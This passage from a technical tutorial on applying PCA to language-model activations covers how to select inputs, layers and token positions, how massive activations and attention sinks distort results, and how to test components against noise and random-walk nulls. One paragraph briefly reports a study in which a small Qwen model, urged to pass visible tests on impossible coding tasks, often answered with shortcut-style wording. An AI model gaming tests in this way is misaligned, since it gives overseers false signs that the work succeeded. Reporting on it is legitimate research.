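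Clean-up can also push states in an unintended direction. Hinjos and Urcelay ran their procedure without steering, starting once from proteins that mix well with water and once from proteins that repel it. Both groups drifted towards the middle of the scale without the clean-up, but became more water-repellent with it, by 1.15 and 0.54 points. This happened because the diffusion model pulled every state towards the composition it had learned as typical.

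## Collecting and preparing the activations

Before computing components, medoids or clusters, a researcher must decide which inputs to run, which layer and token positions to record, and whether each row should be a single state or an average. The rows then need preparation, because in many language models about 1% of the tokens account for nearly all of the variance.

### The inputs

General text suits questions about a model's overall behavior. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ran ten language models on Wikipedia articles and collected five million states from each. The drawback is that the leading components show the largest differences in ordinary text, so someone interested in contradictions, for example, may find no trace of them in those components.

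A narrow set of matched prompts makes a chosen difference easier to see. Lee wrote 17 groups of five prompts for Gemma 3 4B in *When Language Describes the Impossible* (2026). Each group had a contradictory or puzzling statement, three rewordings of it and a coherent statement on the same topic. For example, one group had a statement about a figure that is both a square and a circle, and a coherent one about a square drawn inside a circle. Matching the topics keeps differences in subject from being mistaken for differences in coherence. But every coherent prompt was also a control, so Lee could not fully separate the effect of coherence from the effect of how the controls were written.

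Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, sampled 30 answers to a single prompt at a time at a high randomness setting, so the differences between rows came entirely from the model's choices while answering. Another language model then named the top two components after reading text generated with the states pushed towards either end of each component. In Qwen3.5-4B, 73% of the names matched a stylistic quality that human annotators had said they would like to control. In the older DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35% did, because the leading components mostly reflected how the answers were structured.

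### The layer

Most studies record the residual stream, and decent evidence supports that choice. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained simple classifiers to predict a word's base form (such as *walk* for *walked*) and its grammatical form from the states of 25 models. In the middle layers, classifiers found the right base form 60% to 90% of the time from the residual stream, but only 20% to 40% from the outputs of the attention layers. Recording a single layer's output still makes sense for studying what that layer adds.

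The choice of layer also affects what can be found. In Li and Subramani's English tests, a word's base form was easiest to read from early layers and became harder to read with depth, while its grammatical form stayed easy to read throughout. Lee's classifiers distinguished coherent from incoherent prompts no better than chance at the embedding, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, but accuracy rose to a peak of 0.79 at layer 18 of 34. A researcher who had recorded only the first few layers would have missed this distinction.

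The share of variance that a PCA plot captures is a poor guide to choosing a layer. In Lee's data, the first two components explained 94% of the variance at layer 12 and 74% at layer 18, yet coherence was easier to read at layer 18. The high share at layer 12 had little to do with the prompts' meaning, as a later example shows.

Researchers give different reasons for the layers they choose:

- Mallavarapu and Gu took the second-to-last layer, to avoid noise from early layers and the last layer's focus on predicting the next word.
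- *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) uses layer 10 of Evo, a model of DNA, because one layer later a few states become enormous and the rest of the structure gets harder to see.
- Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, took the last layer of a small Qwen model because the average states for different kinds of prompt were farthest apart there.

A weakness of Usman's criterion is that it doesn't adjust the distances for the length of the states. The distances stayed below 2.5 through layer 22, then jumped to between 24 and 41 at layer 23. Ning and colleagues found that states in GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B grow much longer in the last block. If the same happens in the Qwen model, some of the jump is just a change of scale. Dividing each distance by the typical length of a state at that layer would show how much of the jump remains.

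Trying many layers and reporting the best one also inflates the result. Lee corrected for this by multiplying the P value at the best layer by 35, the number of depths tested, which raised it from 0.0005 to 0.0175.

### The token positions

The state at a given position depends on that token and the ones before it, not on later tokens. Lee therefore recorded the state at the final token of each prompt, where the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to begin its answer. Li and Subramani wanted states for individual words, so they used the last token of any word split into several.

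Recording every position gives far more rows, but position then becomes a source of variance. In GPT-2, Ning and colleagues found that the average states at successive positions trace a helix visible across the first six components. In LLaMa-7B, the early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud. Someone who coloured those plots by topic instead of position could easily mistake the tail for a group of unusual texts.

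### One token, one answer or one condition

Besides one token's state or the average over one answer, a row can be the average over all answers given under one condition, such as one style of prompt. Each step of averaging removes a source of variation. A rough model of a token's state is

state = overall mean + effect of the answer + effect of the token

If the token effects are independent, averaging over T tokens divides their variance by T and doesn't change the effect of the answer. Suppose the variance between answers is 1 and the variance between tokens within an answer is 20. In a table with one row per token, differences between answers make up 1/21 of the variance, or about 5%. After averaging over 100 tokens, the token effects contribute a variance of 0.2, so differences between answers make up 1/1.2 of the total, or about 83%. The actual gain is smaller because neighbouring tokens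 in real text are related.

Averaging activations over each answer suits the study of tone, topic or persona, which tend to persist through an answer. It also gives every answer equal weight, whereas in a table of tokens a long answer has more rows than a short one. Single-token activations are better for studying grammar, word meaning or anything else that changes from word to word.

Ning and colleagues averaged the same recordings in two ways. Averaging over passages removed the differences between passages and made GPT-2's wavy pattern across positions stand out. Averaging over positions removed that pattern but kept the differences between passages and between layers. They fitted PCA to the individual states and used the averages only for plotting, so the averaging did not affect which directions PCA found.

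Averaging over a condition also removes the differences between its answers, which can be important. Usman gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B impossible coding tasks, followed by messages in different emotional tones. When the message pressed the model to pass the visible tests by any means, 11 of 20 final answers contained wording associated with shortcuts. The row for that condition averages those 11 answers with the 9 that lacked such wording. The main study of the default persona, which has its own section below, also averages many answers into each row.

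### Seven rows, six dimensions

Usman's study illustrates what happens when averaging leaves very few rows. It had eight conditions, each with five runs of four tasks. For each condition, Usman averaged the states at the last token of the 20 final answers, then subtracted the average for the calm message from the other seven. Usman scaled the seven resulting vectors to length one and analysed them with PCA. PC1 explained 59.5% of the variance and PC2 explained 16.8%, together 76.3%.

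That is weaker evidence than it sounds that the model arranges emotional tones in a nearly flat space. By the n − 1 limit described earlier, seven centred rows span at most six dimensions, even if the model's responses to tone differ in hundreds of ways. Seven unrelated directions in a large space would give six roughly equal components, each with about 17% of the variance, so two of them would explain about 33%.

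The result of 76.3% is well above 33%, so the seven conditions have something in common. The effective dimension is about 2.5 out of a possible 6. The data can't show how many dimensions tone would take up with seventy conditions.

The shared baseline also affects the similarities between conditions. Usman reports a cosine similarity of 0.957 between the messages about urgency and those about approval. The relevant comparison is 0.5 rather than 0, because if all eight averages were equally far apart, any two of the differences from calm would form two sides of an equilateral triangle and have a cosine of 0.5.

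Usman found that PC1 lined up closely with a hand-labelled split between positive and negative messages (cosine 0.951), and calls the map exploratory. PC1 may also partly separate explanations from code, because the curiosity message asked for an explanation of why the task was impossible, while the negative messages mostly pushed for a working solution.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

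In most transformers, a few tokens have states many times longer than the rest because a handful of their coordinates take on enormous values, called massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that these values appear only in intermediate layers, in few coordinates and on few tokens. It also reports that the affected coordinates spike together and that their sizes keep almost fixed ratios.

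In Qwen3 8B, large values appear suddenly in the residual stream at the 14th of 72 layers, counting attention layers and MLPs separately. They stay there because each layer only adds to what is already in the stream. The 70th and 72nd layers cancel them by adding values of similar size with the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge within a single layer and keep a stable direction afterwards.

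In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues traced the spikes to particular MLPs. For a spiking token, coordinate k of the MLP's output is approximately

outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

where h is the token's state after rescaling, s is a fixed direction and λₖ is a number that is very large for the spike coordinates. These coordinates all share nearly the same s. A token whose state lines up with s therefore sets off all of them at once, in proportions that depend only on the λₖ. For PCA, the important consequence is that the spikes of different tokens lie along one line, so a single component can absorb them.

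Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Each of the several heads in an attention layer distributes weights over the current token and the earlier ones, and these weights must add up to 1 even when none of those tokens is relevant to the head. In many heads, the weight then goes to the first token, which contributes almost nothing to the head's output, so the head has little effect.

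Rescaling connects the two phenomena. Before a state enters a head or an MLP, the model divides it by its length and multiplies the result by √d. For example, a state of 4,096 numbers in which two are 1,000 and the others are about 1 has a length of about 1,416. Rescaling it to length 64 turns the two large values into 45 and the others into 0.045. This nearly erases the token's information about the text and leaves almost the same vector every time. Heads can learn to send their spare attention weight to this nearly constant vector.

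Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested the link by removing what the first MLP in Llama 3 8B adds to the start token, a special token placed before the text. The start token's state then stayed at most twice as long as the other tokens' states. Normally, 85% to 100% of the heads in the affected layers give the start token at least 30% of their attention on average, but none did after the change.

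Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that massive activations and sinks are separable. They could suppress massive activations while keeping the sinks by changing how a model rescales its states, and they could suppress either without making the model worse at predicting text. The findings are compatible because a finished model such as Llama 3 relies on massive activations to form its sinks, while a model with another design can learn to form them differently.

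### How a few tokens take over PC1

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a very long state must dominate an uncentred table. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other states, and α the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. That direction accounts for M + αR of the table's total sum of squares, M + R, so the best direction must account for at least as much. If M is ten times R, one direction accounts for at least 10/11 of the total, or about 91%.

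Centring does not solve the problem. Suppose a fraction f of the rows sits at distance D from the mean of the ordinary rows, whose own variance is V. The gap between the two groups adds f(1 − f)D² to the variance along one direction, so PC1's share is at least about

f(1 − f)D² / (f(1 − f)D² + V)

If one token in every 128 is of this kind, and V = 1 and D = 100, the gap contributes 77.5 to the variance and PC1 accounts for nearly 99% of the total. Subtracting the mean makes little difference, because one row in 128 moves the mean by less than 1 unit.

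Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share at every depth of Pythia-160M, a small model from 2023, using about 66,000 states. They also ran the same text through three untrained copies with random weights.

| Place in the model | PC1's share, trained | PC1's share, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5% | 4–5% |
| Layer 0 | 10% | 4–5% |
| Layer 1 | 21% | 4–5% |
| Layer 2 | 59% | 4–5% |
| Layers 3 to 6 | 92–93% | 4–5% |
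| Layers 7 to 9 | falls from 91% to 78% | 4–5% |
| Layer 10 | 45% | 4–5% |
| Layer 11 | 64% | 4–5% |
| After the final rescaling | 6% | about 4% |

Training creates the dominant direction. The untrained copies show that the network's design and the method of analysis are not enough to produce it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw massive activations emerge in two Pythia models after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

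The length of the texts matters too, because a collection of short texts has a larger share of first tokens. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 88% of the variance when they cut text into pieces of 128 tokens, 67% with pieces of 512 and 33% with pieces of 2,049. If each piece has the same number of giant states regardless of length, the formula predicts similar values for the longer pieces, 64% and 31%, starting from the 88%. PC1's share of the variance is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the length of the inputs.

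The giant states are not always at the first position. Delisle and Tan recalculated PC1's share in the middle layer of several models from 2019 to 2024, leaving out certain tokens. The next table gives their results. Special tokens are markers such as the start token.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 92% |
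| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token | 98% | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% | 15% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Dropping the first position removes the giant states from GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but barely helps with Qwen-2.5-7B. Even in Llama, it works only if the text begins with the start token, because otherwise other positions also produce giant states. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes attention sinks in some models that differ from the one at the start token, which is another reason not to assume that the first position is the only problem.

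These results also cast doubt on some comparisons between models. Li and Subramani found that the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance drops sharply in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but not in Llama or Gemma. However, they recorded states only at word positions. Llama and Gemma place a start token before the first word, so the data may have left out their largest states.

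The first token can also distort a text's average activation. If it lies 100 units from the rest, it shifts the average by 2 units in a text of 50 tokens and by 0.5 units in a text of 200, so PC1 could end up measuring text length. Mallavarapu and Gu avoided this by averaging only over tokens in the answer, which never include the first position.

### What a high explained variance conceals

When one component dominates, a summary can score well while missing most of everything else. Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance and E the total share that a summary explains. If the summary captures PC1 exactly, the fraction of the remaining variance that it misses is

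(1 − E) / (1 − w₁)

Suppose w₁ is 97% and E is 99%. The summary misses 1% of the total, which is a third of the 3% that lies outside PC1. If w₁ were 99%, a summary that explains 99% might contain only PC1. If w₁ were 5%, it would miss about 1% of what lies outside PC1.

Delisle and Tan found almost exactly this in SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. The error was also hard to spot by looking at the most important features. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start. Many of them were arbitrary pieces of PC1.

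Effective dimension has the same problem because it cannot exceed 1/w₁². When PC1 explains 97% of the variance, the effective dimension is between 1 and 1.07, even if the remaining variance is spread evenly over thousands of directions.

### Ways of dealing with the dominant direction

Leaving out rows is the simplest fix, and it doesn't alter the states that remain. When position doesn't reliably identify the rows to leave out, length often works better. In Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, Delisle and Tan left out every state more than five times as long as the median. This removed 0.8% of the states and cut PC1's share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cut-offs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result at that layer. At layer 30, where the giant states are less extreme, the cut-off of 20 times the median removed nothing, and PC1's share stayed at 75%. Plotting the lengths first helps in choosing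 a threshold.

A summary fitted this way doesn't account for the states left out and may fit them very poorly. When Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE without the longest states and then tested it on all states, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, so predicting the mean for every state would have been more accurate.

Removing PC1 keeps every row but deletes its score on that component. This adds little to a plain PCA, because rerunning it returns the old PC2, PC3 and so on with the same variances, and only their percentages of the total change. A researcher could instead plot PC2 against PC3 from the original PCA. Removal is more useful before clustering, drawing maps or training an SAE, because PC1 would otherwise have the most influence on their results. In Pythia-160M, removing one component raised the share of the 50 most important SAE features that recurred in a second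 run from 4% to 86%. Removing more components, up to 50, brought no consistent further gain.

Deleting PC1 out of habit is risky because, where there are no massive activations, PC1 may be the pattern the researcher was looking for. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and removing it lowered the same measure from 96% to 92%.

Scaling each state to unit length keeps only its direction. The giant states then lie at most 2 units from any other state, so a few of them can no longer dominate the analysis. Scaling also helps when states vary in length for other reasons. At layer 12 of Gemma 3 4B, Lee found that PC1 explained 92.2% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.99995 with the length of the state, so it mainly reflected length. All 85 states came from the final token of a prompt, so dropping the first position could not have helped. After scaling, PC1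 explained 26.1% of the variance.

Ning and colleagues scale their states when they plot several layers together, because states in later layers have larger norms and would otherwise dominate the plot. But scaling can also remove useful information. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean of each state's coordinates and scaled the resulting vector to unit length before training an SAE. This raised the error outside PC1 from 32% to 47%.

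Scaling to unit length doesn't help with a coordinate that is large in every state. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied such "rogue dimensions" in four models from 2018 and 2019. In the final layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180 while the others averaged about zero. One layer earlier, random tokens looked alike because a single coordinate accounted for over 99% of their average cosine similarity. Scaling would not have changed this, because cosine similarity already ignores length.

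Standardising adjusts these coordinates directly by subtracting each column's mean and dividing the column by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has a variance of 1. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the similarity of word vectors with human ratings of word similarity, and found that standardising improved the match in nearly every layer. Subtracting only the mean did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have very high variance. Removing the mean and the top seven components did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

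If one of 128 rows is a giant state, it still lies about 11 standard deviations from the mean in a spike coordinate after standardising. But this affects only a few of the hundreds or thousands of columns, and all columns now have the same variance. Standardising also makes the result depend on the coordinate system, and it can amplify noise because a column that hardly varies gets the same weight as one that varies a lot.

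Whitening applies the same idea to the principal components. Like the Mahalanobis distance described earlier, it divides each score by the standard deviation of its component:

yⱼ = zⱼ / √λⱼ

ZCA whitening, a common variant that Feucht explains, rotates the result back to the original coordinates. Whitening makes no sense as preparation for PCA, because it gives every direction the same variance and leaves no leading component to find. It also amplifies components that are almost pure noise, and it is impossible if any component has zero variance.

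Delisle and Tan therefore add a small constant, one ten-thousandth of λ₁, to each λⱼ before taking the root. In Qwen-2.5-7B, λ₁ is so large that this constant equals roughly 8% of all the variance outside PC1, and it is probably larger than nearly every other eigenvalue. If so, whitening shrinks PC1 drastically and leaves most other components in about their original proportions, which may explain why it worked so much like removing PC1. Whitening lowered the SAE's error outside PC1 by 39%, and removing PC1 lowered it by 38%.

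Model designers can also keep the giant states out of the data. In DINOv2, an image model, PC1 holds 96% of the variance of the states for image patches, compared with 4% in a version trained with four extra tokens, called registers. The registers take over the role that some patches would otherwise play.

### The network uses what these steps discard

The network depends on massive activations, though all of these remedies treat them as a nuisance. Delisle and Tan replaced each state's score on PC1 with the average score and measured the prediction loss in natural-log units per token. They also tried replacing it with the average score for the same token position, and repeated the first test with random directions instead of PC1.

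| Model | Unchanged | PC1 set to its average | PC1 set to its average at that position | Random direction set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |

Removing PC1 from Qwen-2.5-7B's activations raises the loss by 5.9, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 350. An interpretability method that discards PC1 therefore leaves out a component the model needs in order to work.

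The column with position averages shows why discarding the large value at the first position can still be reasonable. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the average for each position works as well as the true score. These models need a very large value at the first position, but it does not have to depend on the text. It behaves like a fixed part of the model, so it can't help explain how the states for one text differ from those for another. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the position average is not good enough because it matters which tokens carry the large values, and that depends on the input.

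Most of what a state reveals about the text also seems to lie outside PC1. Delisle and Tan tried to predict from Pythia-1.4B's states how uncertain the model was about the next token. The states accounted for 74% of the variation in uncertainty with or without PC1, while PC1 alone accounted for 5%.

In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers of their models, and found that the ones that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. Delisle and Tan's newer results do not contradict this, because they intervened in middle layers, where many later heads still use the large values. Intervening close to the source of these values did even more damage. When Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 part of one early MLP's output in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9, and restoring the correct PC1 score in the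 middle layer barely helped.

The best preparation therefore depends on how the states will be used. Removing or shrinking the dominant direction is usually right for studying how inputs differ. Anyone who puts altered states back into the network has to restore that direction first, as Delisle and Tan do by adding PC1 back to their SAE's output.

Each state's original length and PC1 score are worth storing beside the cleaned rows, even for a purely descriptive analysis. Lee picked out SAE features that seemed to respond to particular kinds of puzzle, then compared them with the lengths of the original states. Some of the features active on almost every prompt had correlations with length as strong as 0.91, so they may have reflected length more than meaning.

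## How many components to keep, and whether the pattern is more than chance

PCA returns components for any table, even one of random numbers. A researcher with 400 prepared states gets up to 399 components, ranked by variance, and has to decide how many to keep. The researcher then has to show that those components reflect something the network learned, because chance, the order of the inputs and the inputs themselves can all produce components that look meaningful.

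### Rules for choosing k

The simplest way to choose the number of components, k, is to plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keep the components before the bend where the steep drop levels off. This works well when a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. But many plots have no clear bend, and two people can choose different values of k from the same plot.

A variance threshold removes that judgement by keeping the fewest components that together explain a fixed share of the variance. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) use 99% in *Progressive Cramming*. They look for a single input vector from which a frozen language model can reproduce a whole text, and repeat the search as they lengthen the text one token at a time, which gives a sequence of vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 83 components on average to explain 99% of the variance in a sequence. However,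 the choice of 99% rather than 90% is arbitrary, and massive activations can give PC1 enough variance to meet a threshold by itself.

The effective dimension needs no threshold, but nothing guarantees that the components beyond it are unimportant.

These rules can give very different answers for the same table. In the earlier example, with one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred of 1, the bend comes after 1 component, the effective dimension is about 4, and a 90% threshold keeps 81 components. Keeping one component is right if the hundred small ones are noise, but rebuilding the states with at most 10% error takes 81. We can't tell from the eigenvalues alone which of these applies.

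Another option is to choose the number of components, k, by cross-validated reconstruction. The program fits PCA to some states and hides some coordinates of each remaining state. It then estimates the component scores from the visible coordinates, predicts the hidden ones, and picks the k with the smallest error. Hiding coordinates is necessary because adding a component never increases the error in rebuilding fully visible states, even if the component is noise. With coordinates hidden, useless components increase the error because they fit accidents in the visible coordinates and carry them over into the predictions. SOCR, a statistics teaching resource at the University of Michigan, lists this method alongside parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those of random data, and the broken-stick rule. The broken-stick rule keeps the leading components whose shares of the variance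 exceed the expected lengths of the corresponding pieces, longest first, of a stick broken at random into as many pieces as there are components.

Researchers can also choose k, the number of components to keep, by how much of the network's accuracy those components preserve. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained small networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei. They rebuilt the activations from the first k components and ran the rest of the network on the result. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the accuracy, although the number differed between layers.

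A k chosen this way applies to one task and one layer, and it can be far smaller than the k a variance threshold would give. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied one-layer transformers with states of 64 numbers. Capturing 99.9% of the variance required 43 to 46 components, but three directions chosen partly for their effect on the output were enough to preserve the models' accuracy.

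### Components of pure noise

Suppose each of 400 states consists of 4,096 independent random numbers with variance 1. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix will be about 17.6.

This happens because there are too few rows. The total variance is about 4,096, or one unit per column, but 400 centred states can vary in at most 399 directions. The nonzero eigenvalues must therefore average about 10.2. They also differ from one another by chance, and random-matrix theory gives the approximate limits of their range:

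largest ≈ (1 + √(d/n))²

smallest nonzero ≈ (1 − √(d/n))²

Here d/n is 4,096/400 = 10.24, and its square root is 3.2. The largest eigenvalue is about (1 + 3.2)² = 17.64, and the smallest nonzero one is about (1 − 3.2)² = 4.84. More rows bring the eigenvalues closer to the true value of 1.

| Independent states | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 17.64 | 4.84 |
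| 4,096 | 4.00 | close to 0 |
| 131,072 | 1.38 | 0.68 |

The last row is optimistic for real activations, because tokens from the same passage are related and count for fewer independent states.

In the table of 400 states, a threshold of 90% of the variance would keep more than 300 components of noise. Testing them on new data would reveal this. A fresh set of noise states would have a variance of about 1 along the PC1 fitted to the first 400 states, compared with 17.6 for those 400.

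Noise also distorts real components. Suppose one direction has a true variance of ℓ and all the others have a variance of 1. Writing γ for d/n, the direction stands out from the noise only if ℓ is greater than 1 + √γ, which is 4.2 for 400 states. Above that point,

largest eigenvalue ≈ ℓ (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1))

cos² ≈ (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1))

where cos is the cosine between PC1 and the true direction. With ℓ = 10, the largest eigenvalue is about 21.4, clearly above the noise limit of 17.6. But the cosine is only 0.64, so PC1 points about 50 degrees away from the direction it is supposed to estimate. A component can pass a test for chance and still be a poor choice for steering.

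### Shuffling, splitting and untrained networks

The noise formulas assume that all columns have the same variance and that rows are independent. Activations satisfy neither condition, so it is better to build a null model from the actual table or network.

One common procedure shuffles the columns:

1. Shuffle the entries within each column separately. Every column keeps its own values, but the relations between columns disappear.
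2. Run PCA on the shuffled table and record the eigenvalues.
3. Repeat this, for example, 1,000 times.
4. Keep PC1 if its real eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the shuffled PC1 eigenvalues. Do the same for PC2 and so on, and stop at the first failure.

*Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of coupled neurons, used a permutation test of explained variance with 10,000 iterations. The test's P value is the fraction of permuted results that exceeded the real one.

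The four-state table from earlier shows why such a test is necessary. Its PC1 explains 90% of the variance, but PC1 explains at least that much in 8 of the 24 ways to shuffle the second column against the first. The P value is 1/3, so the table provides almost no evidence of a relation between the units.

Column shuffling depends on the coordinates, which is a drawback for the residual stream. Rotating the states so that each column is a principal component makes the columns uncorrelated, so shuffling them barely changes the eigenvalues, and even a strong component fails the test. Shuffling also makes the rows independent of each other. *Factor-Based Framework for Multivariate and Multi-step-ahead Forecasting of Large Scale Time Series* cites the view that dependence between rows needn't limit PCA when it isn't used for statistical inference. Testing whether a component is more than chance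 is statistical inference, so the dependence matters here.

Split halves test whether a component recurs in new inputs. The researcher divides the inputs at random into two halves, keeping all tokens from one text in the same half, and runs PCA on each. If a₁ to aₖ are the leading components in one half and b₁ to bₖ those in the other, their overlap is

overlap = (1/k) Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)²

The overlap is 1 if both sets of k components span the same space, and it averages k/d if the sets are unrelated, where d is the number of dimensions. For ten components in 4,096 dimensions, unrelated sets average about 0.002. Comparing whole sets is safer than comparing individual components, such as the PC2 from each set, because components with nearly equal eigenvalues can swap order or mix.

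*Topographic gradients of intrinsic dynamics across neocortex*, a study of brain activity, kept two components because they were reproducible, together explained more than 70% of the variance, and resembled earlier findings. Agreement between halves of the data rules out accidents of sampling, but it doesn't rule out artefacts, because a PC1 made of massive activations will appear in both halves.

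Untrained networks help to identify patterns that come from the architecture and the inputs. The researcher runs the same inputs through several networks with the same design but different random weights, then prepares and analyzes their states in the same way. Patterns that appear in these networks don't require training.

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) combines this control with shuffled category labels, a shuffled order of layers, and plots made with t-SNE and UMAP as well as PCA. Shuffling the layers is a reasonable check on measures such as path length and curvature, but it can't test PCA itself, which gives the same components whatever order the layers are in. Agreement between plotting methods is also limited evidence, because all of them can reproduce a shape that comes from the smoothness of the data.

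### Waves and arcs from smooth sequences

In many tables of states, the rows have a natural order because they represent layers, token positions, training checkpoints or inputs such as the numbers from 1 to 100. If neighbouring rows are similar, PCA tends to produce wave-shaped patterns, even when the underlying process has no rhythm or direction.

The clearest case is a random walk, in which each state is the previous one plus a random step:

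xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the principal components of a random walk. In a space with far more dimensions than steps, random steps of equal expected size are almost at right angles to one another. The dot product of two states then depends only on how many steps they share, which is the number of steps taken to reach the earlier state. The table of dot products is therefore nearly the same for every random walk. PCA scores depend only on that table, so they are nearly the same too, apart from scale and sign.

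For a long walk of n steps, the score on component k at time t is proportional to

cos(πkt/n)

and the component's share of the variance is

6 / (π²k²)

PC1 accounts for about 61% of the variance, PC2 for 15%, PC3 for 7% and PC4 for 4%, so the first two together account for about 76%. The position along PC1 moves steadily from one end to the other, which looks like progress. The position along PC2 moves out and comes back, which looks like a change of course halfway through.

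Plotting PC2 against PC1 gives an arc. With θ = πt/n, the coordinates are proportional to cos θ and cos 2θ, and because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the points lie on a parabola. Other pairs of components produce loops and crossings. These are Lissajous curves, the paths of a point that swings at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely. The steps need only a mean of zero and a finite covariance that covers many more dimensions than there are steps, so they don't have to follow a bell curve.

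The usual rules for choosing k don't give a warning:

| Rule | 400 states of pure noise | Random walk of 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Bend in the plot | No clear bend | 2 or 3 components |
| 90% of the variance | More than 300 | 6 |
| Effective dimension | About 364 | 2.5 |
| Broken stick | 0 | 11 |

Column shuffling also fails here. It destroys the walk's smoothness, so PC1 holds less than 1% of the variance in the shuffled copies, compared with 61% in the walk. The test correctly shows that the rows are not independent noise, but a researcher could mistake this for evidence of a meaningful path. A simulated random walk is a better null model for ordered states.

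That comparison weakens the evidence for a simple path in *Progressive Cramming*, where sequences of vectors with 2,048 to 4,096 numbers needed only 30 to 100 components. For Llama 3.1 8B, a random-walk null reached 99% with about 51 components, while the real sequences needed 83. For the smaller models, the real sequences needed slightly fewer than the null. The low dimension therefore comes mostly from the vectors forming a path, as a random walk does too. Tarasov and colleagues also found that different learning rates led to equally good vectors that were far apart and nearly at right angles, so the set of working vectors is much larger than any one path.

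Real processes often have a pull back towards the centre, which weakens the effect. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein modelled this with

xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

where α is the strength of the pull. Such a walk loses track of its past after roughly 1/α steps. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the curves looked almost exactly like those of a free random walk when α was 0.0001. They began to deviate visibly at 0.001 and were unrecognisable at 0.1. The risk is therefore greatest when states stay related over most of the recorded sequence.

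Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier, during training. The curves from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that PC1 held more of the variance, as it would with a steady drift. The same mathematics applies to any ordered set of vectors, including a sequence of activations.

Random walks are not the only source of such waves. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Maxwell Shinn's demonstration that PCA produces "phantom oscillations" in signals that are smooth or slightly shifted in time. Suppose every recording contains a single bump, f(t), but it comes a little earlier in some recordings. For a small shift δ,

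f(t + δ) ≈ f(t) + δ f′(t)

The main difference between recordings then has the shape of the bump's slope, f′(t), which is positive on one side of the bump and negative on the other, so PC1 looks like an oscillation even though no recording oscillates.

Circles can arise in a similar way. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) shows that PCA gives waves when a system's statistics are the same at every location. If the locations also form a ring, each frequency usually comes as a sine and a cosine with equal variance, and plotting one against the other produces a circle. A circle for the days of the week might therefore show only that each day's state is most similar to those of neighbouring days. This similarity is a real property of the states, but it doesn't show that the network computes with angles.

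The same caution applies to the helix that Ning and colleagues found in GPT-2's average states at successive positions. States that change smoothly with position would be enough to produce waves of several frequencies, so the helix is good evidence that the states change smoothly but weaker evidence that GPT-2 encodes position in any particular way.

### Turning points in trajectory plots

The random walk shows that a PCA path can bend even when the network hasn't changed its strategy. Researchers who study training often treat such a bend as the moment when the strategy changed.

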